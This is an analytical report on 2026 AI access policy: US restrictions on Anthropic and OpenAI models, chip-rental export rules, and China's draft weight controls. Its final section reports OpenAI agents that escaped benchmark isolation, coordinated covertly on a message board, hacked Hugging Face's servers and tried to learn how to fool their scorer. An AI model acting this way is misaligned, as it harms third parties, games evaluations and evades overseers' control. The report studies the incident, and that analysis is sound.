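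Anthropic said the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company argued that no developer could release anything if regulators recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

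Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and sided with Anthropic. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry believed the action had a factual basis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. He found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. The National reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to express concern.

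The public evidence favours Anthropic but is incomplete, because the government never published its assessment. A request to find and fix flaws is also hard for any safeguard to handle, since a defender and an attacker would phrase it the same way.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Officials who had heard this could reasonably want proof that the public version was safe.

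Officials soon asked OpenAI for restrictions too, which suggests that their worries went beyond Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's supporters may still suspect a political motive. In March, the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of AI, and Anthropic had sued. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the government as now considering Anthropic too dangerous for either the government or foreigners to use.

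### Twenty customers for Sol

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 Sol, but on June 26, at the government's request, it offered the model only to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. The Associated Press reported that the administration had approved these customers. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which customers were taking part.

OpenAI said Sol did not reach the Critical level for hacking in its safety rules. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack but didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI had used over 700,000 chip-hours, equal to about 80 chips running for a year, on automated attempts to break the safeguards. It acknowledged that tests can't cover every way people might combine the model with other tools.

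The same day, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring only the more dangerous model makes sense if officials trusted a short list of customers more than they trusted Fable's safeguards.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that the company had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks". Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

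The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8. That was 12 days after the preview began, which is too little time for defenders to find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes. OpenAI said one purpose of the preview was to learn whether the model's safeguards interfere with ordinary work, and 12 days is long enough for that.

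### How voluntary was it?

The June order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But another section preserves the powers that agencies already had, and Commerce had used one of them to require a licence from Anthropic. The order therefore does not conflict with Commerce's directive. *Trump puts allies on notice* (Axios, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again even after the restrictions ended.

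OpenAI was free to refuse the government's request in June, but its rival Anthropic had just lost its two newest models overnight. Anthropic had a reason to avoid a long fight, since it had filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public. The Center for American Progress argues that the July clearance turned government approval into standard practice. Lutnick's wording supports this, since he announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

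Neither company rejected government involvement altogether. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from customers who need them, including defenders. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

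Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bipartisan AI bill, complained that the administration was deciding company by company who got access. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. A company left off the list of 20 had no published criteria to meet and no obvious way to appeal. The free-speech group FIRE worried about a few people controlling a powerful means of expression without democratic accountability.

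The best argument for acting by request and letter is that a law would have taken time to pass and the models were already arriving. But the need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy, and Commerce could have published its criteria for choosing customers without revealing the jailbreak.

On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House had begun dictating which companies and agencies could use the newest models (republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Previously, Anthropic had chosen the members of Glasswing, and OpenAI had chosen the members of its similar programme, Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) connects the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle.

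A White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve private companies' releases, and the White House described participation as voluntary. CNBC's sources claimed that officials were choosing who gets early access, which is a different decision from whether a company may release a model, so the two accounts don't quite contradict each other. The June order itself provides for the government to help select early users.

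### Allied governments and foreign companies

Foreign customers lost access to Fable in June without warning, although nobody had accused them of anything. A Frankfurt bank that used Fable to check documents would have had to switch models over a weekend, and would now know that an American official could force it to switch again.

The ban also conflicted with Trump's own programme to export American AI to allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that the directive showed the strategy behind the programme was "no longer relevant" to decision makers. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects other countries' growing desire for their own AI to hinder the government's export plans. The State Department answered that protecting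 critical technology and ensuring American dominance "are not mutually exclusive".

The two can be compatible if customers know in advance which models they may buy and what could end their access, but in June customers didn't know this. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

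Some foreign companies may keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that such models would be attractive for some uses because companies can run them with relatively little risk. But he didn't think any other country was close enough to the United States in chips and data centres to make the administration reconsider. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that foreign leaders at the G7 summit in June discussed "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American companies, but knew they couldn't ignore the leading models.

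Excluding foreigners also weakens the defence of American computers, because people all over the world maintain the software that runs on them. OpenBSD, for example, is based in Canada, and under the June directive its Canadian developers couldn't have used Mythos 5 to check their code unless Commerce gave Anthropic a licence. Anthropic had planned to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and it continued this work with the administration after the restrictions ended.

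### The trusted partner list and the tiers that followed

The administration had finished its voluntary framework by August 4, when officials met AI companies to discuss it. Senate Democrats complained the same day that the administration's governance of AI was unpredictable, according to Gioino's *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (2026). The government still hadn't published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

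Companies wanted to join the trusted partner programme because members could use the most advanced models before the public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested that membership might be among "the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access is valuable even to a company with no interest in security. For example, a software maker could improve its products with a better programming model that its competitors will not get for another month. Unless the government limits what members do with the models, a programme meant for defenders also gives its members a commercial advantage, and companies have a reason to lobby for a place.

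OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in tiers in September. In a September 1 post, *Path to Astra*, it classed the model as its first at the Critical level for hacking. Two days later, it began offering Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and API customers to follow within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. It planned to widen access with looser safeguards through Daybreak.

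During Sol's preview, almost no one could use the model at all. Astra's tiers restrict only its hacking abilities, so a bookkeeper in the lowest tier loses nothing, while a security researcher there may find the model useless for work. Tiered access depends much more than the preview did on safeguards that withstand attack, because anyone who gets past them has access to a Critical model.

On October 6, Anthropic introduced a similar program that lets security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. These teams face fewer automatic blocks than other customers. Members of Glasswing move to a tier called Specialized Access. The program gives small security companies a way to apply, which a list of invited partners does not.

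On December 3, officials met representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX to discuss a voluntary accord that the companies had signed in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of the deadlines concerned who may use a model or how a company gets onto the trusted partner list.

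## Export controls on rented chips and on model weights

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this extension of export controls to the use of a hosted model unprecedented. Two measures that autumn concerned the chips and weights that foreigners need to run a model themselves. On October 16, China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of its most advanced models. A US rule that took effect on November 19 limits how many advanced chips a data centre abroad can rent to Chinese companies.

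American companies design the best chips, and Chinese companies publish the best open weights, so each government is restricting what its own companies supply.

### Chips that never enter China

The United States required a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre, upload its own model, run as many instances as the chips allowed, and receive the output over the network.

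Renting chips gave the company much more freedom than buying answers from Claude, and it could use them for training as well.

For years, the US Commerce Department treated renting out computing capacity as outside its export rules. Under its earlier guidance, quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a company supplying computing capacity wasn't exporting anything, because it sent the user no goods, software or technology.

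The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says an older rule already required a licence if a Chinese company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. At a site with 10,000 H100s, a Chinese company could therefore rent 4,900 without a licence.

### Twelve million units of processing performance

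Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP, to companies from the listed countries. TPP measures a chip's peak speed:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

A chip can do about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the number of bits gives about the same TPP for either. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The newer B200 does 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s or 333 B200s. Renting 760 H100s at late November's prices would cost about $20 million a year.

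The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from countries of concern from using American chips "to train advanced SI models" (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI, short for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI. The threshold suits that purpose. The largest Chinese training runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% of their rated speed, 4,900 H100s could complete a run of that size in four months, while 760 would need just over two years.

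The threshold restricts running a model less severely. In Epoch AI's median estimate for OpenAI, each H100 did the work of about 15 people on tasks that GPT-5 could handle, so 760 would do the work of about 11,000. TPP also measures only arithmetic, but how fast a chip reads its memory often limits how fast it can generate tokens. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under earlier limits, does about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic but reads its memory faster.

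BIS adds up all the computing power that a data centre supplies to companies from the listed countries. Twenty Chinese customers with 50 H100s each would put a site over the threshold, although none of them could train much alone. BIS also combines the totals for "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads "as a unified whole".

A company might rent 700 H100s at each of ten sites. If it trains a single model across them, the chips must constantly exchange results, so the sites surely count as linked. Copies of a finished model can run at each site without exchanging anything with each other. If BIS treated the ten sites as separate, the company could run about 100,000 workers without any site needing a licence. But a system that sends each request to whichever site has room might be enough to link them, so the need for a licence depends on how BIS reads the definition.

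WilmerHale considers the threshold low. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have let companies export more than twice as much as a small order without a licence.

### Who has to know the customer

Before this rule, in January 2024, Commerce proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report any that train large models useful for hacking. It hadn't finalized the proposal when the Biden administration left office a year later. The proposal covered only American providers and their foreign resellers, so it wouldn't have applied to a Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips.

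The new rule affects that company through its suppliers. Before selling it chips, an exporter has to find out who its customers are and who owns them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the rule presumes that the exporter knows a licence is necessary, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). A data centre that promises its tenants confidentiality may therefore be unable to buy chips.

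Ownership can be hard to trace. Suppose a Malaysian reseller rents 2,000 H100s and sublets 800 of them to a start-up in Singapore whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The data centre bills the reseller, but the 800 chips count towards the threshold because the rule covers indirect access. WilmerHale reads the rule as also covering a permitted customer that uses the chips to train or provide models for a company from a listed country. On that reading, a firm that sells only a model's answers could put the company it rents chips from over the threshold.

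Johnson's article says the restricted data centres are in embargoed countries. The law firms instead read the rule as applying to data centres anywhere, based on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The rule does not exempt data centres that American companies run abroad.

The rule now requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who uses them. BIS thinks chips sent to these countries are unusually likely to end up with prohibited users. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments every month, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones.

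BIS made an exception for data centres that supply computing power only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that chooses which videos to show. The system can't generate anything new, and the exporter must report the arrangement. A Chinese social media company could therefore rent thousands of chips to rank videos. The same chips can run a language model at night, when fewer people are watching videos, so the data centre would have to prevent that.

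### Does Commerce have the authority?

According to WilmerHale, BIS had pushed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law to control cloud access. The bill has some bipartisan support but hasn't passed, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. A company that sues over the rule can cite BIS's push for the bill as evidence that existing law doesn't give the agency the power it now claims.

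The rule attaches the licence to the hardware, which gives it some legal basis, because American law already lets Commerce limit what foreigners do with American chips after export. BIS also says that a data centre's change from a permitted use to a prohibited one counts as a "transfer" of the chips, even though nobody moves them. The rule's legal basis is therefore probably stronger for new shipments than for chips a Malaysian company imported lawfully in 2024.

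Existing data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. Legal 500 says sites without a licence face "future export restrictions". These would matter much less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to expand.

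The rule's origin may not help the government defend it in court. BIS (2026) said the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. Commerce also put the rule into effect before asking for comments, which are due by January 19, 2027, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

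### Chips as a chokepoint

The main argument for controlling chips is that copying weights and distilling models are so hard to stop. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Inspectors can count them, and a buyer who uses a million has to find buildings and electricity for them. Chips also age, so a country cut off from new ones falls further behind with each generation.

Chip controls limit how many copies of a model someone can run far more than whether they can run one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has over 2 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill at least 25 H100s, which would cost about $74 an hour to rent. A spy agency could easily afford this. To replace a million office workers, a company would need nearly 70,000 H100s, about 90 times the new threshold. Chip controls are therefore much better at slowing a rival country's training and mass use of AI than at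 stopping a few hackers.

Some evidence suggests that export controls slow training in China. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that no released Chinese model has used 10^26 FLOP, and says that China remains short of computing power compared with the United States. Yet the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored only 5 points below Claude Fable 5 on Epoch's capabilities index. Chinese developers have partly compensated with designs that use only a small part of the model for each token, and probably with distillation.

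Smuggling is an obvious way around the controls. Johnson cites reports that an associate of the Chinese company Megaspeed helped broker $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips. If only 1% of them went missing, an inspector would have to notice the absence of 3,000 chips, which would amount to four times the threshold if they were H100s.

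If Chinese companies can't rent American chips, they may switch to domestic ones, which would give Chinese chip makers more money to improve them. Washington would also lose influence, because it can threaten to cut off a Malaysian data centre's chip supply but can do little about a Chinese data centre that uses Chinese chips. This argument for allowing rentals gets stronger as Chinese factories increase production. Until those factories can meet demand, a Chinese developer that loses 5,000 rented H100s can't simply replace them at home.

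Compliance is probably cheapest during a shortage, because a data centre that has to turn away a Chinese tenant while rents are rising can usually replace it. The cost is higher for a site built around one large Chinese customer, and Dechert warns lenders that such sites may lose the income they need to repay their loans.

The licensing rule for the five countries is less targeted, and it partly supports Gomes's concern about poorer countries. If a Brazilian hospital wants to run an open-weight model on new American chips, its supplier now needs a licence, even though the hospital has nothing to do with China.

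### China's draft limits on weights

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48 on October 16. It would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and training methods, if the model meets any one of these tests:

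- its training used at least 10^26 FLOP
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it is at a "globally leading" level, meaning in the world's top ten

In the United States, a 2023 executive order by President Biden also used the figure of 10^26 FLOP, as did the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on weights. The second test covers more Chinese models. As of October 20, ChinaTalk counted four with at least 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.

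The two tests can give very different results for the same model. The name of one of the Qwen models, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates that it has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 95 billion of them for each token. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens, which is a guess, the total would be

6 × 95 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

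That is about a sixth of the first threshold, but the model is well over the second. A developer could avoid the second threshold by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights, but staying under it would get harder as models grow. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

The top-ten test is the vaguest. The draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts, and a model could qualify on overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or popularity. A small, cheap model with only moderate capabilities could therefore need a licence because many people use it.

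Separate entries in the draft cover the training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combines these with the size test, but the Chinese law firm JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) treats them as independent. The draft would prohibit exporting a model trained on China's "core data" and require a licence for one trained on "important data", which regulators define as data whose leak could harm national security, the economy or public safety. It would exempt a model from these rules if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it meets some further conditions. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be 15 billion. A developer that collected its text from the open web may not know how much of it is important data.

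The draft would also prohibit the export of certain AI systems for writing malicious software and require a licence to export AI-assisted tools for finding software flaws, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

### When a model leaves China

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reprints in full the Ministry of Commerce's answers to questions about the draft. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreign customer's use of a Chinese model through an API, a website or an app would not count as an export, because the customer receives only answers. Installing a lightweight version on a user's own device would not count either.

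Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export. If the servers belong to the Chinese developer's own cloud, the ministry would grant a licence automatically, because it considers the risk easier to control there. A Chinese developer that sells through Amazon's cloud, as Z.ai does, may therefore face a closer review than one that runs its own servers.

The consultation on these limits ended on November 15, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on December 3, still describes them as a draft.

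However, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since October 16. According to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must register before it sells a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership. It must name the recipient and destination, describe the intended use, and estimate the value. The ministry can require registration in other cases.

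The requirement about foreign owners addresses a gap exposed by Manus, a Chinese agent start-up. Manus moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. After a security review, Chinese authorities forced the companies to reverse the deal. Once the revised catalogue takes effect, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company moved to Singapore first.

### What could happen to open-weight releases

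In July, the ministry had considered limiting foreigners' downloads of Chinese weights while letting them use the models through the cloud, according to a Financial Times report cited in 聯合新聞網's *中國也打算緊縮AI與晶片技術出口管制 限制海外下載「模型權重」*. Some technology companies objected that the stricter ideas would slow China's progress.

The October draft restricts publication much less. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, so developers could publish as soon as they file the paperwork. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* presents this as support for open-source development.

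A new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so the first release would still need the automatic licence. The ministry could later decide to review applications instead of granting them automatically, which would let Beijing stop future releases without passing another rule. Beijing can't recall the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. ChinaTalk expects developers to have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

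It's unclear whether developers already have to register when they publish weights. An open-weight licence lets foreigners use Chinese technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. Akin says the ministry hasn't yet decided which activities companies must register.

If Beijing did stop new releases, it would affect prices as well as access. If Moonshot sold the successor to Kimi K3 only through its own API, it would be the only seller and could charge a markup until a competitor caught up. Hackers who avoid hosted models would also have to use older models for longer.

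Indian companies that use models from DeepSeek and Alibaba can keep running the versions they have, but they can't be sure they will be able to download future ones, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026).

### Which control reaches what

The AI Diffusion Rule would also have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, though it exempted published weights. BIS said in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The United States therefore has no general licensing rule for model weights, although Commerce can still send a letter to a particular company, as it did to Anthropic.

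| Measure | Chips | Rented chips | Weights | Hosted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US remote-access rule, in force | Yes, for data centres above the threshold and for five more countries | Yes, above 12 million TPP | No | Possibly, if the chips serve a company from a listed country |
| AI Diffusion Rule, rescinded | Yes, worldwide | Only by limiting where chips went | Advanced closed models | No |
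| US letter to Anthropic, lifted in June | No | No | Two models | The same two models |
| Remote Access Security Act, not law | Already controlled | Would authorise limits | Not its main target | Unclear |
| China's Announcement No. 48, draft | Some designs, but not finished chips | No specific limit | Yes, above any one threshold | No |

Both countries' rules can affect a single customer. Suppose a bank in Kuala Lumpur wants to check loan applications with a new Chinese model that has 3 trillion weights. To keep its customers' records in the building, the bank needs the weights and enough chips to hold them. Under the draft, the developer would get an automatic licence if it published the weights, but would have to apply for one in the ordinary way if it supplied them only to the bank. The American rule also requires a licence for new Nvidia chips because the bank is Malaysian.

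The bank could instead run the published weights on an American cloud company's servers in Malaysia, because the new rule for the five countries exempts American recipients. It could also use the developer's API. If the developer hosts the API on rented American chips in Malaysia, those chips count towards the data centre's 12 million TPP. If the developer hosts it in China, neither the remote-access rule nor the Chinese draft applies, but the bank has to send its customers' records to China.

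## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

Customer lists and export controls restrict outsiders' access. They didn't help in July 2026, when OpenAI's own instances broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do it, whereas the Claude instances in the 2025 espionage campaign were following instructions.

On July 7, OpenAI began testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program and bring back a string of characters as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but the isolation failed.

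OpenAI and a team of outside investigators from METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research each published a report on August 26. The outside team's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an unreleased research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

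OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories between July 10 and July 13. Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. OpenAI didn't detect the suspicious activity until July 19.

### What the agents were after

Some ExploitGym tasks are impossible, though their designers didn't intend this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

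Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer in their written reasoning, 89 hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI model classified the agents' reasoning, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications carefully.

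The attack was unnecessary even for cheating, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check the method. The agents had drawn the same wrong conclusion from a paper about ExploitGym, and the board spread the mistake instead of correcting it.

### One chance in a thousand, a thousand times

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misbehaving on a given day. If they behave independently, about one misbehaves each day. But if they all misbehave in response to the same trigger, such as a sentence on a web page, and it turns up on one day in 1,000, then all 1,000 misbehave on that day and none on the other 999.

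| On a given day | Independent instances | Instances that all respond alike |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number that misbehave | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none does | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that ten or more do | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all do | practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

The company with independent instances has an incident on almost two days out of three, so it soon learns that it has a problem. The other company has a 69% chance of getting through a whole year without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that a large group of copies is safe. Testing instances one at a time doesn't help much, because each instance has the same 1 in 1,000 chance at both companies.

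If they cooperate, a thousand misbehaving instances can also do more than a thousand times the harm of one. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with far more time. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others.

### How much copies err together

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how closely the errors of copies match. Ten copies of a small Meta model bet on which of two answers to a question was true, with 50 questions in each trial. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. With *N* copies and a correlation of ρ, the group is worth

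*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are worth 1.4, and so are a thousand. In the experiment, groups of 5 to 40 copies were right 66 to 70% of the time, no better than one copy working alone.

Giving the copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. The correlation averaged 0.40 between models from different developers. It seems to come partly from the training that teaches a model to prefer the kind of answers its developer wants. In one model, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The test questions concern common misconceptions, so the figures may be higher than in ordinary work.

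Buying from several companies offers less protection than one might expect, because different companies' models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models in a set of 71 both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

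Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of the same applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants were rejected by every employer, compared with the 0.3% expected if the employers had chosen independently.

The worry about everyone using the same system is older than today's language models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for each member. Suppose two banks' loan officers each wrongly reject 15% of good applicants, and a program wrongly rejects only 10%. If the officers err independently, about 2% of good applicants can't get a loan from either bank. If both banks use the program, that rises to 10%.

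How much of this similarity is excessive depends on what it is compared with. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any measurement depends on how we assume independent models would behave and on which models and questions we include. For example, models with nothing else in common will often get the same question wrong if it is hard for everyone, so a correlation of 0.70 on a set of questions partly reflects how hard the questions are.

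Shared errors could also have affected the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had six days to examine about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a model used as a judge overrated weaker models that made the same mistakes it did.

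### Same weights, different conduct

About 500 of the 1,200 agents on the board didn't join the attack, so shared weights did not make every agent do the same thing. Most of the 500 probably weren't on the board at the right time, and few seem to have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined. The investigators found one agent that decided not to take part because the activity was malicious, and OpenAI quotes two more that declined.

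The more important difference is between the 1,200 agents and the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. An agent with a solvable task had little reason to look for help, and an agent with a small budget had less time to find the board. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the same model, with unchanged weights, ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

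Messages on the board changed the agents' behavior within hours. On the morning of July 11, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Then one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, word spread on the board, and participation rose to over 90%. The worked example assumes that the trigger reaches every instance at once, but in this attack it spread through the board.

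Agents with the same weights also took on different roles. One with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and some recipients passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or indirectly. These roles made the agents' actions more varied, but most of them served the same plan. A company that gives its copies different jobs may therefore get more varied mistakes, as in Begin and colleagues' experiment, without any copy objecting to the plan.

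One agent's approval could override another's doubts. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but went ahead after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Agents also restrained each other, though less often. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them sent an alert.

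### One correction for every copy

OpenAI could withdraw the research model by restricting access to a single set of weights, whereas an employer whose 700 employees had attacked another company would have had to deal with each of them separately. Copies of a model can all fail in the same way, but their host can also correct them all at once, which makes a fault in a hosted model much easier to repair than a bad habit in a workforce.

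The correction has to address the cause, however. Agents had built a message board during training in May, and OpenAI wiped it when rebuilding the affected system on July 6. By the evening of July 8, new agents had set up another. The research model had been trained while the first board existed, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Wiping the board deleted the messages but did not change the model's tendency to look for other agents.

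A bad correction also reaches every copy. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) warned that programmers who rely on the same few models could put similar security flaws into software at several large companies. An update that made a popular model repeat one insecure coding pattern could spread such flaws quickly.

### Who answers for 700 agents

Punishing the agents would be meaningless. The eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running by early on July 12. Responsibility falls on OpenAI because no customer was giving orders, but the law is less settled on what exactly OpenAI did wrong.

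On September 29, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the attack. The suit relies partly on a California law against intentionally accessing computers without permission, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. No person at OpenAI intended the attack, but the group's founder, Tyler Whitmer, argues that the law should still apply when an AI system does the act. OpenAI called the suit baseless. Hugging Face didn't sue, and its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources.

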